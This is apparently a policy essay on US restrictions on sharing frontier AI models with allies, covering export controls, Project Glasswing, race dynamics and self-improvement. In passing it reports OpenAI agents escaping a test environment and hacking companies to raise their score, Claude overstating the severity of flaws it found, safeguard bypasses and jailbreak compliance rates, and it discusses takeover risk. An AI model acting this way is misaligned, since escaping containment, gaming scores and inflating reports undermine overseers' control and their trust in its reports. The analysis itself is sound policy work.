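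No state is publicly known to have stolen a frontier model's weights. Unauthorised use is better documented. The Next Web reports that a small group from a private online forum gained access to Anthropic's Mythos on the day the company announced the model's limited release. There is no sign that the group got a copy of the model. In April, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked AI companies whether they would tell the government if one of their own models tried to send out its weights (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026).

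**Resale.** The proxy services that sold Claude to Chinese laboratories are the clearest case. They resold ordinary commercial access and needed no government's help.

Staff and others with access to a model can leak it. In January 2024 an unreleased Mistral model appeared online, and Arthur Mensch, the company's chief executive, said an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The year before, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who applied for them, and within about a week somebody posted them on a public forum. Staff can also take know-how. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI secrets to benefit China.

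**Shared data centres.** Chinese companies have gained access to computing power by renting American chips in other countries. A foreign operator with physical access to the machines might also copy a model's weights, but no such case is publicly known.

The closest thing to a case about an ally is SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile carrier. In early June 2026, it was one of roughly 150 organisations that joined Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing Mythos with defenders of computer networks. The White House soon asked Anthropic to revoke the carrier's access over alleged ties to China, and Anthropic complied at once, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*.

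The evidence against SK Telecom looks weak. It had seven employees in China and about $1.9 million of revenue there in 2024. It also kept a stake worth roughly $17 million in a joint venture with a Chinese state-owned carrier. The concern was mainly about its parent, SK Group, whose other companies have large semiconductor and energy interests in China. But SK hynix, the group's memory-chip maker, had received Mythos in the same expansion. SK Telecom denies any ties to China, and nobody has shown that it passed anything on.

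The risk one more recipient adds depends partly on how many there already are. Suppose each organisation with access to the technology has a 2% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 26% with 15 organisations and 95% with 150. Adding a 151st raises it by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

The 2% is invented, but the pattern matters for weights because a single leak gives the rival a permanent copy. An official who has already approved 150 recipients therefore prevents very little by refusing one more. Remote access is different because the provider can close a leaking account. Each further leak then gives the rival access again, so the 151st recipient may add about as much risk as the first. This is a serious concern only for restricted models like Mythos, since resellers already offer the public ones.

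### The April refusal and the June executive order

In April, the White House refused to let Anthropic give Mythos Preview to about 70 more companies because of possible misuse and scarce compute. Both reasons applied whether or not the companies were foreign. The National Security Agency was already using the model, and officials feared that serving some 120 organisations would leave the government too little computing power, according to The Next Web.

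After the refusal, Anthropic submitted a list of 111 organisations, which the administration reviewed and approved, according to a Washington Post account relayed in *South Korean Telecom Firm Suspected of Ties to China* (Kim, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed that it had given access to about 50 more, but did not name them for several days. At that point officials began to consider export controls, which they used weeks later.

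On 2 June President Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which told agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government a frontier model up to 30 days before release and agree with the government on which "trusted partners" would get early access. The order says it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence for new models (quoted in Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

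The administration finished the framework in August but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Semafor describes it as a way of evaluating cybersecurity risks and reports that the White House does not plan to publish the details. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), outsiders still could not tell in mid-October whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The United States may therefore have a general but unpublished rule on giving frontier models to allies.

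### The order of 12 June

Ten days after the executive order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the letter that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It was an "is-informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation.

Lutnick's legal grounds concerned military intelligence. One of the powers he cited applies where there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users in countries of concern, as Mayer Brown explains. The letter named China and Russia among those countries, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. This risk could in principle justify refusing an ally, since technology sent there could leak to one of those countries. But Lutnick described a leak that would help a foreign spy agency rather than a foreign AI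 laboratory.

Other officials gave more specific reasons:

- An administration official told Axios that the department acted after another company claimed to have got round the safeguards on Mythos. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until America's own national-security systems were hardened, which could take a few weeks (Axios' *Scoop*).
- David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that a trusted partner had shown how to get round Fable's safeguards, and that this made the model usable as a cyber weapon. In his account, Anthropic refused either to fix the flaw or to withdraw the model (Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).
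- A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release (Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).
- Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". He confirmed that other agencies had not formally reviewed it, according to S&P Global (2026).

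Anthropic replied that the tester had found a narrow trick that revealed a few minor flaws. It said the government already knew about these flaws and that other public models could find them too.

There are competing explanations for what set off the order. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* lists the South Korean carrier's access, the Pentagon's long-running dispute with Anthropic, and the safeguard bypass. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking abilities, which suggests that the dispute with Anthropic played some part. However, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, so Anthropic was not officials' only concern.

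None of these explanations involves AI research. The official who spoke to Axios expected the problem to pass within weeks, once American networks were more secure. The self-improvement argument would have applied for longer, because a model that speeds up a foreign laboratory's research would continue to do so after those networks were secured.

### The allies' requests and the end of the order

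Representatives of several allied governments discussed wider access at the G7 summit in Evian in June, mainly with Lutnick. They considered a scheme for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to diplomats cited in a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. The aim was to let G7 members strengthen their cyber defences. A White House official said only that the administration was in open communication with its allies and was still addressing its security concerns.

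Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June, when he allowed certain trusted partners and their foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again and lifted the restriction on Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic described the partners as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. According to Axios, Lutnick cited "significant progress" in talks with Anthropic in his letter and said the company had put suitable safeguards in place against diversion.

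On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models entirely. He again referred to an evaluation of diversion risks, and to two weeks of work with Anthropic to analyse and approve Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* found it unclear which changes had persuaded the department. Anthropic did announce several:

- new filters on Fable 5 to block more cybersecurity tasks;
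- government access to models and safeguards before release;
- sharing of information about misuse and ways round safeguards;
- staff and resources for joint research with the government.

Blocking attack code does not stop a foreign laboratory from using a model in its research. For a time, the new filters also sent some ordinary coding and debugging requests to an older model, which would have slowed such a laboratory slightly. Anthropic called this a side effect and planned to reduce it. If officials had feared faster research abroad, they would presumably have asked for limits on research use.

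The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that trusted partners should help shape such controls instead of having them imposed.

Over the summer the government became routinely involved in model releases. In July the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a broad launch. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that by the middle of the month the administration was dictating which companies could have new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Kessler told Congress that companies that did not follow the voluntary process now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal".

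In an August 2026 letter, five Democratic senators asked the administration what standards it used to restrict foreign access, which legal powers it relied on, and how it would avoid cutting off users in allied countries. Without public answers, an ally cannot know what it would have to do to qualify for access.

### Britain's testers

In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

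A senior administration official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. Asked why the United States should go first, the official answered, "Because they're American companies," and said this was the policy for every new frontier model. The request was for a delay, and the stated concern was again cybersecurity.

Self-improvement would have been a particularly weak reason for the delay, because testers who train no frontier models gain almost nothing from a few weeks' access. The risk of theft from the institute would be a better reason for caution, but holding a model back for a few weeks only postpones that risk.

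The White House had dropped the request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The article gives no official reason. Two days before the Telegraph report, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, so the reversal may have been part of a broader shift towards taking AI safety more seriously.

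### The November rule on remote chips

The government next restricted access to computing power. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November, companies need a licence to supply advanced American chips if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use them to provide significant computing power to Chinese customers. The rule also covers customers from other countries under an American arms embargo and from Macau. A subsidiary is covered if its ultimate parent company is from China or any of these other places.

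"Significant" means more than 12 million in total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 H100s. That is about a hundredth of the compute at Huawei's Inner Mongolia campus. A Chinese start-up could still rent a small cluster abroad, but a laboratory could hardly train a frontier model within the limit. Customers can't easily avoid the limit by splitting work across several sites, because the rule counts the combined performance of data centres that share work over a network.

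Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the government also makes contestable claims about whether some of the earlier arrangements were legal.

Some of the new requirements apply to friendly countries. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence because of the risk of diversion, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. The rule also restores licence requirements for several other groups of countries, one of which includes the Gulf states. Here the US government is judging the risk of diversion by where the chips are going and who owns the buyer, whatever the local government's intentions.

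The official reason for the rule was that companies could get around existing limits on chip exports by renting the same chips in third countries. The rule came from the Treasury and the National Security Council, and the press release calls AI "super intelligence" throughout but doesn't mention AI systems that improve themselves (Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026)).

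In its effects, though, this rule comes closer to the self-improvement argument than any of the year's decisions about models. According to Morrison Foerster, American chip controls since 2022 have aimed to limit the compute that Chinese companies can use to develop frontier AI, for civilian as well as military purposes. Slowing a rival's AI development is therefore a goal in itself, and by the capability-gap calculation, withholding chips slows a rival more than withholding an AI research assistant does.

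The rule also formally removed model weights from the list of controlled technologies. The Biden administration had added them in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the control. Commerce can still send a company a letter like the one in June. But an administration that feared self-improvement would have had good reason to keep the control, because weights give a foreign laboratory far more than remote access does.

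### Who has mentioned self-improvement

No executive-branch official quoted in accounts of these decisions gave self-improvement as a reason for refusing a model to a foreign government. One of them may have done so in private, and the unpublished framework may mention that reason. The closest statements on record come from Banks, who sits on a Senate committee that oversees export controls.

In a June letter quoted by Insurance Journal (2026), Banks told senior officials that AI might pose new kinds of risks once it could do much of the work of AI research very quickly. He also mentioned experts' doubts about keeping such systems under human control. Banks wanted agencies to consider this possibility in the voluntary testing of new models, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026).

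Banks came closer to the argument in an August letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He asked when companies expected AI to speed up AI research substantially, and how hard it would be for China to steal the weights of the companies' best unreleased models (Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (2026)). The two questions cover most of premises 1 to 3, but Banks did not connect them. He proposed better security, more oversight of unreleased models and talks with China about shared risks, but did not propose refusing models to allies.

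Bessent has expressed something like premise 4. In June he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (ChinaTechNews, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). He was talking about the race as a whole, not about who should have access to a model. Still, he took part in the June negotiations with Anthropic, and his department helped write the chip rule. It would be surprising if concern about China's pace of development had influenced neither.

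The April memorandum from Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was about distillation. So the American government has publicly opposed helping China build better models, whether with chips or with copied answers. Officials could also argue for withholding a model from an ally because it would speed up AI research, but as far as the public record shows, they have not.

### Whether China restricts its own models

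China does not appear to have a general ban on foreign use of its AI models, but it can legally restrict AI exports. In 2020 it added several AI technologies to its list of controlled exports, including speech recognition and personalised content recommendation, and its Commerce Ministry cited national economic security as one reason. The change gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok's recommendation algorithm. It applied to the technology behind products, and foreigners could still use the products themselves.

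If Beijing accepted the self-improvement argument, it would have to stop Chinese laboratories from publishing the weights of their strongest models, since anyone who downloads the weights can use them for AI research indefinitely. The laboratories that have begun to keep their best models private may have done so to make money. In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, including American laboratories.

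## Whether a faster rival is a harm

In the worked example, a year of shared access narrows a rival's gap with the leader by about two months of ordinary progress. Under premise 4, that is a harm. People who agree may fear that the leader will lose a lasting advantage, that a closer race will make every developer less careful, or that the rival will lose control of its own AI. Slowing the rival addresses some of these fears better than others.

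### What a lead could be worth

The largest advantage a state could gain from superintelligence is what *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls a "strategic monopoly". The paper defines superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that had it might be able to locate every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, or build an effective missile defence. Its rivals' nuclear weapons would then no longer deter it, and it could dictate terms to them. A lesser advantage is "subnuclear dominance", in which a state has overwhelming cyberweapons or drones but its rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

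Self-improvement is one route to either prize. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a laboratory running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, the laboratory would do a decade's work in a year, and a rival six months behind would trail by five years of ordinary progress. The researchers think the leader's advantage could last for years or indefinitely.

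Anthropic recommends a more modest goal, a lead of 12 to 24 months. In the future it hopes for, China does not match the best American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI, secure their computer networks and bargain with Beijing from a strong position. If China led instead, its government could automate surveillance and enforcement, which have so far required many willing people. Anthropic dislikes the word "race" because it expects a continuing contest with no finish line, in which a lead always has some value.

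With help from Mythos, the developers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Anthropic points out, the Chinese state could have used it to find those bugs and break into American infrastructure. This is good evidence that a lead of a few months can matter for cybersecurity, but it falls far short of showing that anyone could achieve a strategic monopoly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Other sceptics they cite expect spies to make any lead short-lived.

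The leader also has to use its lead well. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends using it to develop AI more slowly and safely. In an illustrative calculation, the group puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if American companies go at full speed, and at about 40% if regulation slows them down but keeps them ahead of China. These numbers are guesses. On this view, a lead is valuable mainly because it gives the leader time to be careful, and a leader that goes at full speed anyway gets none of this benefit. American developers were ahead throughout 2026 and, apart from a partial pause at OpenAI in the summer, they did not slow down.

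### Sabotage and mutual deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues advise against trying for a strategic monopoly, because they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. If the leader's project succeeds, its rivals are at its mercy. If the leader loses control of the AI, they are in danger too. Either way they have a reason to stop the project, and they could do so in increasingly drastic ways:

1. They spy on the developer to find out what it is building.
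2. They secretly degrade its training runs, using hackers or insiders.
3. They openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply with cyberweapons.
4. They bomb data centres or the power plants that supply them.
5. They threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI.

The leader can't easily protect itself. Building a large data centre deep underground takes three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and a rival could sabotage it before it opened. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that states will hold back from seeking dominance because they expect their projects to fail. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep the standoff stable, they recommend that states say clearly what they would respond to, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections. The powers might eventually end the standoff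 by jointly supervising a slow process of self-improvement and sharing the benefits.

If deterrence works like this, the leader loses less to a faster rival, because it could never have turned its advantage into dominance. A very large lead might even be dangerous, since it would give the rival a reason to attack. The theory also doesn't support withholding models from allies. Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep models that could be used as weapons away from terrorists and rogue states, but they recommend that several responsible states have them.

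Deterrence could also fail. Rendall and colleagues point out that political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late, and that cyberattacks may not do enough damage. They also doubt that a country would go to war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, although war would become more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that any standoff based on deterrence will be temporary, because chips and algorithms will keep improving.

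A lasting lead is therefore most plausible if rivals notice it too late or can't do anything about it. In that case, letting a rival catch up could greatly harm the leader. But an official who relies on this argument has to believe that China would fail to stop the United States from gaining permanent dominance.

### Whether a close race makes developers careless

Suppose a laboratory could spend three more months testing a model before using it. The delay would cost it some revenue if its nearest competitor were a year behind, but it would also lose its lead if the competitor were only a month behind. The competitor faces the same choice, so both may skip the tests and end up in about the same relative positions, with less safety work than either wanted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this as a collective action problem.

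Governments may behave similarly. Anthropic expects that, in a close race, they would be reluctant to regulate for fear of falling behind. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that officials would accept a 10% or greater risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were losing to an adversary. By comparison, when Manhattan Project scientists feared that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a risk of no more than three in a million.

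Much of the evidence comes from people in the industry. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no laboratory could slow down alone. Employees should be well placed to judge this pressure, although companies also benefit if people believe that competitors force them to hurry.

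In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Their choices depended on what their opponent had done before, and those who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. An experimental game is very different from a company with thousands of staff, but the result is a problem for supporters of restriction, because restriction leaves the rival further behind. A larger lead could make the leader more careful but the rival less careful.

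Slowing a foreign rival also doesn't reduce competition inside the United States. The essay *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race* describes the race as primarily one between American laboratories. If so, OpenAI would still have to compete with Anthropic and Google even if China stopped developing AI. The foreign race probably matters more to the government, which could restrain all three companies at once but might not be willing to while China was close behind.

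Restrictions could also prompt a foreign rival to speed up. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence and that American policy could provoke it to start. This would be a security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to make itself safer alarms another, which responds in kind. American rhetoric is already alarming. In 2024 a commission set up by Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" If Washington announced that it was withholding models because self-improving AI could decide the contest, Beijing might well conclude that it had to move faster. A refusal on cybersecurity grounds would be less provocative.

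On the other side, Anthropic notes that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and launched some of its main chip programmes years before the American export controls. China would therefore be trying to catch up anyway. But American restrictions could still push it from wanting a strong AI industry to racing to build superintelligence. This is mainly a concern about measures aimed at China, such as the November chip rule, since refusing a model to Estonia would hardly change Beijing's plans.

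### Who might lose control first

If a rival lost control of a very capable AI, the damage might spread beyond its borders. Anthropic argues that Chinese laboratories are less careful than American ones. As of 2025, only 3 of the top 13 Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. An American government centre found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for American models.

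Those percentages measure how easily people can misuse a model. They are weaker evidence about whether a laboratory could keep control of an AI doing the laboratory's research. The missing test results are more relevant, but a laboratory may test its models without publishing what it finds.

American laboratories are further along, so they are likely to face the danger first. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doubts that any laboratory has solved alignment (getting an AI to pursue the goals its developers intend) and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to get a better score. Hendrycks and colleagues think loss of control is the default outcome of self-improvement at full speed,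 whichever country starts it.

In the worked example, refusing to share a model for a year would delay a Chinese accident by about a month and leave the risk of an earlier American one unchanged. The delay could help if the United States learned how to control such systems before the Chinese accident and told others. Otherwise, the delay matters mainly if the rival's attempt adds a new danger to the one the leader has already created.

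### Conitzer's game

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) models this as a game between two players, which could be companies or countries. Each chooses whether to start recursive self-improvement. A player that starts gets a benefit of 1, and the other gets no benefit from it. Each process started also does expected damage of *r* to both players.

Suppose first that the damage adds up, so that two processes do 2*r* to each player. One player's payoffs are then:

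| | The other starts | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1 − 2*r* | 1 − *r* |
| **Hold back** | −*r* | 0 |

Starting adds 1 − *r* to a player's payoff whatever the other player does, so a self-interested player starts if *r* is below 1. If both start, each gets 1 − 2*r*, which is negative if *r* is above 1/2. If *r* is between 1/2 and 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both players start although both would be better off if neither did.

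Conitzer also considers the opposite assumption, that a second process does no further damage. This would be true if self-improving AI either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. Each player then loses *r* if anyone starts. His four examples come out as follows:

| Expected damage | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the other starts | Neither starts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
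| 1/4, adds up | 1/2 | 3/4 | −1/4 | 0 | Both start and both gain |
| 3/4, adds up | −1/2 | 1/4 | −3/4 | 0 | Both start and both lose |
| 3/2, adds up | −2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Neither starts |
| 3/2, does not add up | −1/2 | −1/2 | −3/2 | 0 | Both start, or neither does |

In the last example, a player should start only if the other one does. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who like candles and live in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one of them will light candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too. Both would be better off if neither lit any, and nothing prevents them from agreeing to that. He suspects AI developers would fail to agree only because they have become used to pushing ahead.

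In the version where the damage adds up, the leader loses another *r* when a rival starts, even if the leader has already started. In the version where it does not, a leader that has already started gets 1 − *r* whatever the rival does, so slowing the rival makes the leader no safer. The truth is probably somewhere in between. Two laboratories could make the same mistake because they use similar methods, but they could also make different ones.

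The game leaves out the fear of domination. Suppose that in the third example a player that holds back while the other starts loses a further 0.6, because the other can then dictate terms. If one player starts, the other now gets −2.1 by holding back and −2 by starting, so it does better to start too, whereas neither player wanted to start before. A belief in strategic monopoly can therefore create a race that the danger alone would have prevented.

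Conitzer has both players choose at the same time, but in reality one is ahead. If the leader chooses first in the fourth example and the rival can see what it does, the leader should hold back. The rival will then hold back too, and both get 0 instead of −1/2. In the prisoner's dilemma, holding back first doesn't work, because the rival starts anyway.

The rival also has to be able to see that the leader is holding back. Laboratories use new models privately for months before releasing them, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes this lag in its model of a race. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a theoretical result that hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Letting rivals inspect each other's laboratories might therefore improve safety more than keeping one of them a month further behind.

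### Howard's proposal to restrict the leader instead

In June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 with a safeguard that silently passed some requests about advanced AI development to a weaker model. After complaints from researchers, the company made the switch visible. It defended the limit partly on national security grounds, saying, for example, that it did not want adversaries to use Claude to optimise their own chips (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*).

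Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, proposed the reverse. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, but everyone else could use it for that. In a thread that Willison (2026) reproduces, Howard wrote that the frontier would by definition not advance, and that no laboratory would gain a dangerous amount of power. Howard does not want a slowdown and would prefer to spread self-improvement as widely as possible. He was challenging companies that have the best model and say that AI should slow down.

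The leader would give up a lot by transferring its technology. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, said the Astra model was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while outsiders could not use it. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) reports that his team became so much more productive that it moved some plans up by six months.

But the frontier would still advance, because the leader could keep working with its previous model and a rival with access to the best one could eventually build something better. If the rule cut the leader's speed from 2 to 1.5 times the ordinary pace, while access raised the rival's from 1.5 to 1.68, a gap of 6 months would close in about 33 months. Until then, the frontier would advance at three quarters of its former speed. After that, the rival would have the top model, so the ban would apply to the rival instead. If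 the leader's closest rival were only weeks behind, the two might swap places several times a year.

The rule would be difficult to enforce. Somebody would have to compare models, including unannounced ones, to decide which was best, and a company could make its model do badly on the tests. Inspectors would also have to distinguish frontier research from ordinary programming at a company where AI writes most of the code.

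The essay on internal model transparency avoids some of these problems with a different rule. Once a laboratory uses a model internally, it must offer the same model to researchers at other laboratories. Inspectors then wouldn't need to rank models or classify research. A better research assistant would no longer give its developer an edge, so each laboratory would have a reason to let the others pay for developing one. However, a company could offer a weakened version or charge a prohibitive price, and the essay concedes that the American government can't yet verify compliance with rules about internal models.

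Another possibility is to hold back every laboratory equally. AI Futures Project suggests letting companies use a model for AI research only once perhaps nine months have passed since it finished training, and having outside auditors check how they use their models. This would slow self-improvement without giving foreign laboratories anything new.

If Howard's rule applied across borders, Chinese laboratories could use the best American model for research that its developer was not allowed to do with it. People who support restriction because a lead may last would find this absurd, but those who mainly fear that one company will end up with all the power would see it as the purpose of the rule.

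### Concentrated power and an agreed slowdown

This second fear predates current models. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argued that strict licensing of AI models would concentrate power in ways that could not last. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) thinks the industry is moving towards a "permissioned frontier", where scientists need the approval of a few private companies to do important work. He thinks this also harms safety, because medicine, aviation and engineering became safer when many capable people could find and correct mistakes.

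Self-improvement makes the concern more serious. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* argues that automated research can turn a small lead into a decisive one. If so, whoever holds the lead may become too powerful for anyone else to restrain. Anthropic wants democratically elected governments to have that responsibility. An American official may find this reassuring, but an ally without access would have to trust both Washington and a few American companies for as long as the lead lasted. The ally would have more protection if it shared control of the most dangerous work. Forethought suggests giving an international project a monopoly on the largest training runs aimed at automating AI research or at other potentially catastrophic abilities, and leaving the rest of AI development open.

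Sharing the models themselves would make it harder to agree on a slowdown. In June 2026, Anthropic said that a meaningful pause would require several laboratories at or near the frontier, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on each other (quoted in Goldstein, 2026, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). Any laboratory that quietly carried on could take the lead. Each additional frontier developer is another party that would have to agree and could cheat. The essay on internal model transparency acknowledges this drawback of its own proposal, which would bring lagging laboratories back into the race.

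This is a good argument against helping new frontier developers emerge, but most recipients of a shared model would not become frontier developers. If Estonia used Claude in every ministry, an agreement to stop training frontier models would still not need Estonia's signature. The United Arab Emirates might be different, since it will have the chips, and access to weights or training methods would give it some of what it still lacks.

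China would have to be part of any lasting agreement whether or not it had American models. Access to them would matter more if the United States paused alone. If the leader in the worked example stops after a year without having shared its model, the rival is 12 months of ordinary progress behind and works at 1.5 times the ordinary pace, so it catches up in 8 months. With sharing, it catches up in just under 6 months, or in about 6.5 if the leader withdraws the shared model when the pause begins. Sharing therefore shortens the possible pause by 1.5 to 2 months.

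The real pause could be longer in both cases, because Chinese laboratories learn so much from American models and methods that they would slow down too. AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. Either way, losing this time matters only to a government that would use it to pause.

A lead might also help produce an agreement. Anthropic expects safety talks with China to go best when the United States is far ahead. But a country that is far behind has reason to refuse a freeze, because it would then stay behind permanently. The essay on internal model transparency predicts that China would accept a rule requiring both sides to share models, because such a rule favours whichever side is behind. Washington could therefore offer access to its best models in return for limits on Chinese development, which would be a reason to withhold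 them until China agreed.

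## What wider access brings, and what refusing it costs

Premise 5 holds only if restriction does more good than harm. The harm includes losing whatever good the recipient would have done with the model, some of which would have benefited the United States. The best-documented benefit in 2026 was finding flaws in software.

### Flaws found through Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview to search their own code for flaws. Within about a month they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, whose network carries much of the world's web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two Firefox versions earlier.

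The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that by October, Anthropic had counted at least 129,000 verified flaws that its partners found between April and July, and another 5,500 from its own scans of open-source software. More than 33,000 had so far proved serious. Only some partners answered the survey behind these figures, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher.

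Finding a software flaw protects nobody until somebody fixes it. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the software-flaw data company VulnCheck, tracks Anthropic's public ledger of findings in open-source software. On 2 November it held 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed (VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026)). Since early September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes. The maintainers of curl, a file-transfer tool built into many devices, rejected 19 of 34 reports, rated six as minor and had nine still to assess.

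Claude also exaggerates how serious its findings are. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) reports that, of the findings rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

The ledger probably misses many fixes. Garrity has tracked 442 publicly catalogued flaws that he attributes to Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Open-source software is also the hardest to fix, because volunteers have to check every report, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies fix their own code faster. In three weeks, business customers used an ordinary public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws. Glasswing's partners have presumably fixed a much larger share of their 129,000 flaws than volunteers have of theirs, but the October figures include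 only flaws found, not flaws fixed.

Garrity also points out that attackers are known to have exploited only two of the 442. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it could equally mean that defenders fixed the others before attackers could exploit them.

### Why an ally's software matters to the United States

The roughly 150 organisations that joined the programme in June come from more than 15 countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* lists 14 of them: Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Switzerland and seven members of the European Union. The EU's cybersecurity agency was reportedly still negotiating terms (The Decoder's *Anthropic scales Project Glasswing to 150 partners across 15 countries*). For most of the new partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more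 than 100 million people (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

Much of this software is used on both sides of the Atlantic. Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificate of a bank's website. The fix protects the library's users in every country. Many large American companies rely on business software from SAP, a German firm, so a German engineer who finds a hole in it helps protect those companies too.

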